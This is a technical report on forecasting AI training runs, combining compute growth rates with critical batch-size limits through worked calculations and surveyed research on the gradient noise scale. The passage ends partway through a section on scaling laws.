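# Combining compute growth rates with batch-size limits in training forecasts

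## What is being combined, and how fast is training compute growing?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers). GPT-3, the largest language model of mid-2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and the largest publicly known run since then took more than a thousand times as much. Forecasts of AI progress usually assume that training compute will keep growing by a factor of four to five each year. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 also use training compute, with thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP respectively, to decide which models' developers have extra duties.

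A compute growth rate alone doesn't reflect that every training run has to finish, ordinarily within months. Training is a long series of corrections to the model, each building on the one before, so the computation cannot all happen at once. Extra chips shorten the run only if there is more work for them to do within each correction, which in practice mostly means more data. Beyond a certain amount, more data per correction (a larger batch size) helps very little. Combining a compute growth rate with a batch-size limit is a way to estimate how large a run can become and still finish on time.

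### The parts of a training run

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. It predicts each token from the ones before it, using adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are, so lower is better.

Training lowers the loss by repeating one cycle. The chips run a batch of tokens through the model and work out, for every parameter, which direction of change would reduce the loss on that batch. The list of these directions is the gradient. An algorithm called the optimiser then uses the gradient to make a small change to every parameter. This update is one optimiser step, and the batch size is the number of tokens the model processes per step. Each step needs the parameters that the previous step produced, so the steps must run one after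 another.

Engineers split the work within a single training step across many chips in four ways. Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and its own portion of the batch, then averages the resulting gradients. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications among several chips. Pipeline parallelism places successive layers of the model on different chips, and data pass through them in order. Expert parallelism places different sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips, with each token passing through only a few of the sub-networks. Large runs combine several of these methods. Batch size limits data parallelism most directly, because adding copies of the model helps only while the batch holds enough text to give every copy enough work.

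### From compute to run time

For a language model, a simple product gives a good estimate of training compute:

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token during training. Making the prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Computing the gradient takes about twice as many, which adds four. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters that a token passes through count.

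The same factor of two times three underlies the estimates in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 survey of training compute. One of its worked examples is DQN, a small network that learned to play Atari games. The survey multiplied about 2.5 million multiply-adds by six, by 5 million updates and by a batch of 32 examples, and arrived at roughly 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The amount of data appears there as updates times batch size. Rearranging that product gives the number of steps, and multiplying by the duration of a step gives the length of the run:

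run time = (tokens ÷ batch size) × time per step

The number of tokens a model can be trained on with a given amount of compute depends on the model's size. The usual assumption is the Chinchilla rule, named after a 2022 DeepMind model, that training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given compute budget. Substituting this into the first formula gives compute = 120 × parameters². Parameters and tokens therefore both grow with the square root of compute, so a run with 100 times the compute has ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens.

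The rule is a baseline for forecasts, but it describes individual products poorly because developers often depart from it. A smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to serve to users. In *Reiner Pope*, an April 2026 lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the head of the chip start-up MatX discussed why reinforcement learning may push models to 100 times the Chinchilla amount of data. By the formulas above, a hundredfold higher ratio of tokens to parameters means ten times as many tokens for the same compute.

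Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, illustrates how these quantities combine. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that keeps databases on AI training, estimates with high confidence that its training used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The calculation below is this report's own and assumes round numbers for batch size and step time.

- Tokens: 3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 405 billion) = 15.6 trillion, or about 39 per parameter.
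- Steps, at 16 million tokens per batch: 15.6 trillion ÷ 16 million = 975,000.
- Run time, at six seconds per step: 5.85 million seconds, or 68 days.

Each step in this example takes about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Finishing a step in six seconds requires about 16,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of that period, if each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If each step still takes six seconds, changing the batch size changes the run as follows.

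| Tokens per batch | Steps | Run time | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 3.9 million | 271 days | 4,000 |
| 16 million | 975,000 | 68 days | 16,000 |
| 64 million | 244,000 | 17 days | 65,000 |

Total chip-time is the same in every row because the table assumes that the model learns as much from a token in a batch of 64 million as from one in a batch of 4 million. If that held at every batch size, a developer with enough chips could train at any speed at no extra cost. But when batches are large enough, the model learns less from each token, so a run needs more tokens to reach the same loss. A developer could instead keep the batch small and make each step faster, but communication between chips limits how short a step can be. All 16,000 chips could in principle work on the 4-million-token batch and finish a step in 1.5 seconds, but the less work each chip has, the larger the share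 of the step it spends waiting for data from other chips.

### The two subjects meet in 2018

Batch-size limits have been part of the discussion of compute growth almost since that growth was first measured. In 2018, OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest published training runs had grown about tenfold a year since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI counted compute per model, although the speed of one chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre would have been easier to look up, because limits on parallelism in hardware and algorithms had meant that a single model could use much less compute than the industry owned.

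It explains the history of the trend partly through those limits. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight graphics processors. From 2014 to 2016, large runs used 10 to 100, and diminishing returns on data parallelism limited the value of larger runs. In 2016 and 2017, very large batches, specialised chips, faster connections between chips and methods such as automated architecture search raised the limits for at least some applications.

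That December, Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei addressed the ceiling in OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018). They had trained models on image recognition, language modelling, Atari games and the video game Dota 2 at many different batch sizes, retuning the size of the updates each time, and found that a statistic called the gradient noise scale approximately predicts the largest useful batch. Harder tasks tolerated larger batches, and the best batch size for five-a-side Dota was more than 10,000 times that for the Atari game Pong. The noise scale also typically rose tenfold or more during a single run. If models that are better at their task can use larger batches, then training can become more parallel as capability grows, "removing one potential limit to further growth of AI systems".

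The post explicitly links this to the compute trend, which it attributes to willingness to spend money and the algorithmic ability to parallelise. It describes parallelisability as the harder of the two to predict. The post indicates that useful batch sizes will grow but gives no rate, so they could grow with every generation of models and still grow too slowly for the runs that developers want to do. It has only preliminary indications on whether a more powerful model has a higher noise scale on the same data, which is the point that matters most for forecasting.

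### How fast compute has grown

Growth of ten times a year did not last. In 2024, Epoch AI reanalyzed training compute with about three times as many estimates as it had two years before, and recommended "4-5x/year" as the figure for growth from 2010 to May 2024. This figure summarizes several series that include different models. The last row of the table is a more recent estimate, with the interval reported by Epoch AI.

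| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Ten largest at time of release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Ten largest, after the slowdown | about 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |
| Frontier language models | since 2020, as of 2026 | 5× | 4–6× |

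The slowdown around 2018 is fairly well supported, though its date and size depend on choices in the fit. Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that spent most of their compute on simulating games, cuts the later rate to 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that developers could scale up quickly before 2018 because their experiments were small compared with existing hardware, but that past roughly 10²² FLOP they had to build large dedicated clusters. Language models slowed in the same way slightly later. Their compute grew about 9.5 times a year over the whole period from June 2017 to May 2024, mostly because they started small and caught up with the rest of the field around 2020.

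Epoch AI also tested the range by projecting forward from GPT-3. At four times a year, the largest model would have used 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023 and 4 × 10²⁵ by December 2023; at five times a year, it would have used 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, released in those months, used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, both within the projected ranges. The test is weak because both models were also in the data behind the growth rates, and Epoch AI acknowledged that fits to pre-GPT-3 data alone would have allowed anything from three to seven times a year.

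Training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026. That is a doubling every 5.2 months and a total increase of about 10,000 times. The rate is consistent with the dashboard's spending figures, since training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by 1.49, which multiply to 5.2. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) multiplied older values for the same quantities, 2.6 and 1.35, and got a factor of only 3.5 a year.

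Over five years, training compute grows by a factor of about 1,000 at four times a year and about 3,100 at five times a year, so the choice of rate matters. The recent part of the trend is also less well supported, because developers have mostly stopped publishing how much compute they use to train their models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. The five-times figure describes 2020 to 2025 well but is an extrapolation for much of the time since.

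### Chips, speed and duration

A training run can use more compute with more chips, faster chips, or more time. Epoch AI separated these three factors for the largest models since 2018.

| Component | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× |

On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for about 40 per cent of the growth, run length for a third, and chip speed for the rest. The three medians multiply to 3.6, below the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly, because not every model has a known value for every component. Utilisation, the share of the chips' arithmetic capacity that a run uses, may have added another factor of 1.1 a year, but estimates existed for only 22 models and Epoch AI left it out.

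Run length is the component closest to its limit. Epoch AI finds that language model training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020 (90 per cent interval 1.3 to 1.5, based on 38 models). It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months make no economic sense, and that the trend will reach this limit around May 2027.

This is because a longer run has to start earlier, with the less advanced chips and algorithms available then. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date, so a run of T years has to begin T years before it. If progress in hardware and algorithms together multiplies the value of a dollar of compute by *e*ʳ each year, the run's effective compute is proportional to T × *e*⁻ʳᵀ. The first factor reflects the extra training time, and the second reflects the earlier start. This expression peaks at T = 1/r. Epoch AI's central values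 for yearly improvement are 3 times for algorithms and 1.35 times for hardware price-performance, so r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40. The best length is therefore 0.71 years, which matches Epoch AI's own median of 8.6 months.

The intervals are wide, at 6.1 to 14.2 months for the limit and August 2025 to September 2029 for the date when runs reach it. Some developers may have reached it already. Redwood Research points out that faster algorithmic progress lowers the limit, because a long run then misses more improvements. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the formula would give a limit of 4.6 months. The limit is economic, so a developer can exceed it if it is willing to accept the delay, and it can reduce the hardware part of the disadvantage by adding new chips during a run.

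If training runs stopped lengthening, batch sizes or step speeds would have to grow faster, as the run-time formula shows (this calculation is again original). If compute grows fivefold a year under the Chinchilla rule, tokens grow by a factor of √5, or 2.24, a year. With a constant batch size and a constant time per step, run time would have to grow at the same rate. Runs have in fact been lengthening by a factor of 1.4 a year, so larger batches and faster steps have had to provide the remaining factor of 1.6. Once runs stop lengthening, they have to provide the full 2.24. Over three years, the combined gain required from larger batches and faster steps is then a factor of 11 instead of 4.

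Epoch AI mentions two possible outcomes after 2027. Compute growth could slow, since longer training runs have contributed about a third of it, or developers could compensate by using even more chips, either by building clusters faster or by spreading one run over several sites. The second option puts more chips to work on each training step, which helps only if the step has enough useful work for all of them.

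### A slower scenario

Slower growth in chip supply could also slow the growth of training compute, regardless of batch-size limits. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the combined computing power of the AI chips that manufacturers sell each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 came on the market. Epoch AI also sees signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect the gap before Nvidia's next chip generation.

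The largest training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips for a time, because their developers can take a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together held perhaps 15 to 20 per cent of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If two companies start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple their holdings every year while the total triples, they hold two-fifths after two and a half years and about four-fifths after five. After that they can grow only as fast as chip production does. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from a base that may already be near a trillion dollars in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

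On this basis, a forecast might use compute growth of 2.5 times a year for the largest runs, assuming that they keep a constant share of the world's compute and a constant length. Tokens would then grow by √2.5, or 1.58 times a year. This is almost exactly the factor of 1.6 that larger batches and shorter steps have to supply today, while runs are still getting longer. Halving compute growth from five to 2.5 times a year would therefore not reduce the need for larger batches if run length stopped growing at the same time.

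### The largest runs so far

A forecast also needs a starting point. The largest training run with a public estimate is the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, used 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. The last two figures rest on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. Dividing the compute by the chip-hours gives 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, which is over half the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. That is high for a run of this size, but it would be ordinary if xAI did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, where the chip is twice as fast.

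The evidence for 2026 is thinner and less consistent. On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, who co-wrote the 2018 batch-size study, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some considerably less (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). The figure includes reinforcement learning after the main training phase, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov, who often estimates training compute from hardware, replied there that the largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, could have taken more, since McCandlish said only "most".

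Outsiders estimate the training compute of those models from chips and electricity. A cluster of 200,000 H100s running for three months in 8-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and guesses for Mythos range from 5 × 10²⁶ to about that amount. No developer has confirmed any of these figures. McCandlish also said that outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's training compute, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. He credited much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms.

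| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | Epoch AI estimate |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Outside estimate from hardware and duration |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI calculation from parameters and data |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Outside estimate from hardware and xAI statements |
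| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Outside estimate, speculative |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Outside estimate from vague xAI statements |
| Most Claude models | 2026 | under 10²⁶ | Developer's statement |
| Claude Mythos | 2026 | 5 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ | Outside guesses from chip supply |

Five-fold annual growth from Grok 4 would have produced a run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, but no run in the table comes near that. There may be larger undisclosed runs, but frontier compute may also have grown more slowly than the trend. Doubts about scale were already common in 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that companies were reportedly seeing too little return on larger pretraining runs that year, and that GPT-4.5 disappointed many people. A tenfold error in the starting point shifts every later date in a forecast by 1.4 years if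 compute grows five-fold a year, and by 2.5 years if it grows 2.5-fold a year.

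## Why do larger batches stop saving training time?

Ideally, each optimiser step would follow the true gradient, which is the average over all the text the model could train on. In practice, the optimiser estimates it from one batch, and the estimate differs from the true gradient by chance. A larger batch makes the estimate more accurate, so each step makes more progress. Once the estimate is nearly exact, enlarging the batch can hardly improve it.

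### Averaging noisy gradients

A model with a single parameter shows the effect. Suppose the true gradient is 1 and the gradients from single examples have a standard deviation of 10 around it. One example is then almost useless, because its gradient is nearly as likely to point in the wrong direction as in the right one. Averaging over n examples divides the typical error by √n. The table is an original calculation that assumes normally distributed gradients, and its last column uses a formula derived below.

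| Examples in the batch | Typical error | Chance of the right direction | Progress per step, as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 54% | 1% |
| 25 | 2 | 69% | 20% |
| 100 | 1 | 84% | 50% |
| 400 | 0.5 | 98% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | almost 100% | 99% |

Increasing the batch size from 1 example to 25 makes progress per step about 20 times as large, while the same 25-fold increase from 400 to 10,000 raises it by only about a quarter. The turning point is the gradient noise scale, which is the variance of the single-example gradients (100) divided by the square of the true gradient (1). At that batch size, 100 examples, the typical error in the gradient estimate is as large as the true gradient.

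### Progress per step

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived the relation between batch size and progress from a second-order approximation, which treats the loss near the current parameters as a parabola. For one parameter, let *g* be the true gradient, *h* the curvature of the parabola, *v* the variance of single-example gradients and *B* the batch size. The learning rate *r* is the number by which the optimiser multiplies the gradient to get the size of the update. On average, one step then lowers the loss by

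*r g*² − ½ *r*² *h* (*g*² + *v*/*B*)

The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the cost of overshooting, which increases with curvature and with noise. The learning rate that makes the difference largest is *r* = *g*² ÷ [*h* (*g*² + *v*/*B*)], and substituting it gives

improvement = maximum improvement ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

Here the maximum improvement is *g*² ÷ 2*h* and the noise scale is *v* ÷ *g*². The best learning rate shrinks by the same factor as the improvement, so a small batch also requires small updates.

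A real model has billions of parameters, so *g* becomes a vector *G*, the variance becomes a covariance matrix Σ, and the curvature becomes a matrix *H*, the Hessian. The noise scale is then tr(*H*Σ) ÷ *G*ᵀ*HG*, which gives more weight to directions with higher curvature. Computing *H* takes too much computation for a large model, so researchers usually assume that the curvature is the same in every direction. *H* then cancels, leaving the simple noise scale, tr(Σ) ÷ |*G*|², which is the sum of the variances of the gradient's components divided by the gradient's squared length.

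Measuring the simple noise scale takes little extra computation in data-parallel training, because the chips already compute gradients for parts of the batch before averaging them. Noise makes the gradients of smaller batches longer on average. In the one-parameter example, the squared gradient averages 5 for batches of 25 and 2 for batches of 100. The difference of 3 equals the variance times (1/25 − 1/100), so the variance is 100. Noise therefore contributes 100/100 = 1 to the average for batches of 100, which leaves a squared true gradient of 1. The ratio of the variance to the squared true gradient is again 100.

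### Steps against compute

The formula for one step leads to a trade-off for the whole run. To make as much progress as one step with an unlimited batch, a batch of size *B* needs 1 + noise scale ÷ *B* steps. Each of them processes *B* examples, so the same progress takes *B* + noise scale examples. Adding this up over a run gives

steps = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch ÷ batch)

compute = minimum compute × (1 + batch ÷ critical batch)

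The minimum steps are the number needed to reach a given loss with an unlimited batch size, and the minimum compute is the amount needed with very small batches. The critical batch size is the minimum number of examples divided by the minimum number of steps. In theory, it equals the average noise scale over the run. The second formula strictly describes data, but it also applies to compute because the two are proportional for a model of fixed size.

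| Batch ÷ critical batch | Steps ÷ minimum | Compute ÷ minimum | Useful share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 | 91% |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 4 | 25% |
| 9 | 1.11 | 10 | 10% |

Raising the batch from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size cuts the steps by a factor of 5.5 and increases compute by 82 per cent. Beyond that point, each added unit of compute saves far fewer steps. A run at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps, so even an infinite batch could only halve them. Tripling the batch from there saves a third of the steps and doubles the compute. Legal thresholds include the compute that the large batch wastes.

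The trade-off changes the earlier example based on Llama 3.1 405B, in which 975,000 steps of 16 million tokens took 68 days. Suppose, for illustration, that 16 million tokens was also the critical batch size. Quadrupling the batch to 64 million tokens would then require 2.5 times the compute and shorten the run to 42 days, rather than the 17 days it would take if the number of steps fell to a quarter. At six seconds per step, no batch size could bring the run below 34 days.

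### The 2018 experiments

McCandlish and colleagues tested the theory with the training runs on images, language and games mentioned earlier. For each task they set several performance targets, recorded how many steps and examples the best run at each batch size needed to reach each one, and fitted the trade-off curve to the results. The fit gave the critical batch size, and they measured the noise scale separately from a single well-tuned run.

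The table shows averages over training, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Task (unit of batch size) | Critical batch size | Simple noise scale | Noise scale ÷ critical batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits (images) | 200 | 900 | 4.5 |
| SVHN, house numbers (images) | 500 | 4,000 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs (images) | 900 | 2,000 | 2.2 |
| ImageNet, larger photographs (images) | 15,000 | 30,000 | 2 |
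| Autoencoder on SVHN (images) | 40 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Variational autoencoder on SVHN (images) | 200 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Billion Word, language (tokens) | 100,000 | 150,000 | 1.5 |
| Seven Atari games (frames) | 400–8,000 | 1,000–20,000 | about 2.5 |
| Dota 2, one against one (frames) | 3 million | 300,000 | 0.1 |
| Dota 2, five against five (frames) | over 8 million (estimate) | 24 million | under 3 |

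The trade-off curve fitted most tasks well, apart from deviations at very small batches in a few Atari games. The noise scale was less accurate. McCandlish and colleagues describe it as predicting the critical batch size to within an order of magnitude, which is impressive given that critical batch sizes range from tens to millions. But it was 20 times too low for both autoencoders and eight times too high for SVHN classification, and they had no explanation for these differences. The noise scale is therefore accurate enough for choosing a range of batch sizes to try, but not for a forecast in which a factor of ten matters.

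Language modelling gave one of the closest matches, though the model was a single-layer LSTM, an older kind of network than the transformers used in today's language models. Its critical batch size was about 700 tokens early in training but averaged 100,000 over the whole run, so a measurement from one point can be far from the average.

### Retuning at every batch size

At the same time, Shallue, Lee and colleagues at Google carried out a larger study that did not rely on a theory of noise, *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018). They trained 168,160 models on 35 workloads, each a combination of a model, a dataset and an optimiser. The workloads covered six families of networks, seven image or text datasets, and three optimisers: plain gradient descent and two versions with momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. For every batch size,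 they counted the steps needed to reach a fixed error on data held back from training.

All the workloads went through the same three regimes. With small batches, doubling the batch size halved the number of training steps, which is called perfect scaling. Further increases then gave diminishing returns, and eventually saved no steps. Perfect scaling ended at batch sizes between 16 and 8,192 examples, and the largest useful batch ranged from roughly 512 to 65,536.

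This pattern broadly agrees with the trade-off formula, which has the same two extremes and a gradual transition between them. In the formula, the transition spans about a hundredfold range of batch sizes, from a tenth of the critical batch, where training needs 10 per cent more data than the minimum, to ten times the critical batch, where it needs 10 per cent more steps than the minimum. At least one workload went through the transition over a narrower range. ResNet-8, a small image classifier, scaled perfectly up to 256 examples on CIFAR-10 when trained with momentum, but Shallue and Dahl (2019), in *Measuring the Limits of Data Parallel Training for Neural Networks*, put its largest useful batch at 1,024. The larger ResNet-50 still gained from batches of at least 65,536 on ImageNet.

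The limit depended on the model, the data and the optimiser, but no simple rule described the effect of any of them. Common Crawl, a text dataset about 1,000 times the size of LM1B, did not allow larger batches than LM1B did. For ResNet-8, perfect scaling ended at 256 examples with momentum and at 16 with plain gradient descent. Shallue and colleagues' results show that a limit measured on one workload can't simply be applied to another, though OpenAI thought that differences in the noise scale accounted for much of the variation between tasks.

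Shallue and colleagues warn mainly about the learning rate. Many earlier experiments had tuned it at one batch size and used a rule for the others, such as doubling the learning rate whenever the batch doubles. Shallue and colleagues found that no such rule held consistently. A batch size far from the tuned one can therefore look inefficient only because its learning rate is wrong, which makes the useful limit appear lower than it is. They retuned the learning rate, and usually the momentum, at every batch size, in most cases with 100 trials that did not diverge. With this tuning, they found no evidence that large batches inherently make models worse on new data, although some large batches needed extra measures against overfitting.

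Even this protocol involved judgement, since the researchers chose the ranges of settings by hand. They also doubted that they had tuned the schedules for lowering the learning rate enough. They reported the best trial at each batch size, which a developer with one chance at a very expensive run may not match. None of the experiments used Adam, the optimiser that later became standard for language models.

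### Competing definitions of the critical batch size

Part of the disagreement in later research comes from different uses of the same term. For McCandlish and colleagues, the critical batch size is where a run needs twice the minimum data, an overhead of 100 per cent. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, allow only 20 per cent more steps than perfect scaling from the best small batch would take. They fit the number of steps as *a* + *b*/*B*, where *a* is the minimum number of steps and *b* the minimum amount of data. The two definitions then give

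- McCandlish and colleagues: critical batch = *b* ÷ *a*
- Zhang and colleagues: critical batch = *b* ÷ 5*a* + 1.2 × optimal batch

If the optimal batch is very small, the stricter definition gives a critical batch one fifth the size given by the 2018 definition. If the optimal batch is 256 sequences, as Zhang and colleagues set it, a critical batch of 5,000 sequences by the 2018 definition becomes about 1,300. Mixing up the definitions could introduce an error of up to a factor of five, which is as large as two years' growth in training tokens under the Chinchilla rule if compute grows fivefold a year.

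The optimal batch size gives the lowest loss for a fixed model and a fixed amount of data, regardless of training time. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained a 610-million-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter at a range of batch sizes. With tuned settings, the loss was lowest at 252 sequences, where it was 2.563. It was almost the same at 126 and 504 sequences, but rose to 2.637 at 2,016 and 2.891 at 8,064. A developer who wants to finish sooner would still choose a batch above 252 sequences, because a larger batch can reach the same loss in less time by using more data. Forecasts of the fastest possible run therefore need the critical batch size rather than the optimal one.

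"Noise scale" also has two meanings. *Time Transfer* (2024) points out that Smith and Le had earlier used the name for a quantity that depends on the size of the training set. Their quantity describes how noisy training is under particular settings and does not estimate the largest useful batch.

| Term | What it measures | Relation to the 2018 critical batch |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient noise scale | Variation between gradients, relative to the true gradient | Equal in theory |
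| Critical batch size (McCandlish and colleagues) | Batch that needs twice the minimum data | Same |
| Critical batch size (Zhang and colleagues) | Largest batch with at most 20% overhead | One fifth, plus 1.2 times the optimal batch |
| Optimal batch size | Batch with the lowest loss for given data | Usually much smaller |

### Can the noise scale stand in for the critical batch?

The theory assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. These optimisers adjust the size of the update separately for each parameter, so the noise in the update differs from the noise in the raw gradient. McCandlish and colleagues tried correcting the noise scale for Adam's adjustments, with mixed results.

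Equal curvature in all directions is an even less realistic assumption. In an example constructed for this report, a model has two parameters whose gradients both have a variance of 100. One direction is steep, with a curvature of 100 and a squared gradient of 0.01, and the other is flat, with a curvature of 1 and a squared gradient of 1. The simple noise scale is 200 ÷ 1.01, or 198. Weighting by curvature gives (10,000 + 100) ÷ (1 + 1), or 5,050. The simple version is too low by a factor of 25 because most of the harmful noise is in the steep direction, where there is little left to learn.

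The derivation also considers only a single update, and the update that lowers the loss most immediately isn't always best for the rest of the run. It assumes a well-chosen learning rate too. When McCandlish and colleagues temporarily cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16, the measured noise scale rose by the same factor and returned to roughly its old value afterwards.

The noise scale grows during training, but this is less of a problem for the trade-off formulas. If the batch size is constant, the formulas keep their form and the critical batch size becomes an average. A developer could also increase the batch size during the run, but McCandlish and colleagues calculated that this would improve efficiency by only about 4 per cent for SVHN. The gain in their experiment sometimes looked larger, perhaps because changing the batch size also altered the learning rate.

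Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI made the most direct challenge to the noise scale in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They took copies of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in training, and trained each copy for 2 billion more tokens at several batch sizes, scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the loss at every smaller batch size. It started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The simple noise scale underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model it did not clearly follow the same trend.

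The size of that gap depends partly on the test. Late in a long run, the loss probably falls by much less than 0.01 over 2 billion tokens, so a batch size could pass even if the model learned considerably less from each token. A full training run is better evidence. Merrill and colleagues trained the smaller model on 608 billion tokens, raising the batch in two stages from 1,024 to 4,096 documents, and then on another 50 billion with a falling learning rate. The final loss was 2.543, against 2.549 for a constant batch of 1,024, and the run took 43 per cent fewer steps. A constant batch of 4,096 took 75 per cent fewer steps and ended at 2.551. For this model, batches far above the noise scale raised the final loss very little, if at all.

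A broader test found a smaller discrepancy. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 433 training runs with AdamW, covering image classifiers, language models of up to 1 billion parameters and diffusion models, which generate images. At overheads of 10, 20 and 30 per cent, the noise scale was below the critical batch for language and diffusion models and above it for classifiers. At 50 per cent, the two nearly matched for classifiers, but the noise scale was still too low for the other models. The paper describes the 50 per cent threshold as the 2018 definition, but that definition uses twice the minimum data, which is a 100 per cent overhead. By the trade-off formula, the critical batch would be about twice as large at 100 per cent as at 50 per cent, so the noise scale would be even further below it for language models.

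Aach and colleagues found that the noise scale was consistent across model sizes at the same loss, provided that the learning rate was well tuned. The noise scale could therefore still show how the useful batch size changes during training, even if it is a poor guide to its actual size. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) likewise treats the noise scale as a rough guide to where returns diminish.

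The trade-off formulas have held up better than the noise scale. Bergsma and colleagues tested them on language models trained with AdamW, without measuring gradient noise. For each batch size, they trained on different amounts of data, fitted a curve to the losses and used it to estimate how much data would be needed to reach the same target loss. The resulting step and token counts fitted the 2018 trade-off curve well across model sizes and targets. The fit was worse at very small batches, where the formula implies that smaller is always more efficient but the actual loss starts to rise again. Forecasts of very large runs involve large batches, so they can use the formulas with a critical batch size measured directly from training runs.

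## How fast does the useful batch size grow as training runs grow?

Researchers have measured the critical batch size of language models only at small scale, because each measurement takes many training runs. The largest of these runs used around 10²¹ FLOP, while forecasts cover runs of 10²⁸ FLOP or more. Forecasters therefore need a rule for how the critical batch size grows with the size of the run.

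The proposed rules are all power laws, but they predict the critical batch size from different quantities, either loss, compute or data. To compare them, we can convert each to a batch exponent, the power of compute with which the critical batch size grows. Under the Chinchilla rule, training tokens grow with the square root of compute, so the batch exponent is half the exponent of a law based on data. With a batch exponent of 0.25, for example, a run with 10,000 times the compute has a critical batch ten times as large and 100 times the tokens, so it needs ten times as many steps. The number of steps would stay constant only if the batch exponent were 0.5.

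### Laws based on loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI made the first such forecast for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They measured the critical batch size on small models and fitted it as a function of the loss alone. In their fit, the critical batch size is inversely proportional to roughly the 4.8th power of the loss, so it doubles whenever the loss falls by about 13 per cent. The loss was inversely proportional to the 0.05 power of compute, so the critical batch size grows as the 0.24 power of compute (4.8 × 0.05).

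"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" made an optimistic forecast for training time. It concluded that developers should spend extra compute mainly on larger models, with parameters growing as the 0.73 power of compute and tokens as only the 0.27 power. Since batch size would grow as the 0.24 power, steps would grow as only the 0.03 power (0.27 − 0.24), and a million times more compute would need only 1.5 times as many steps.

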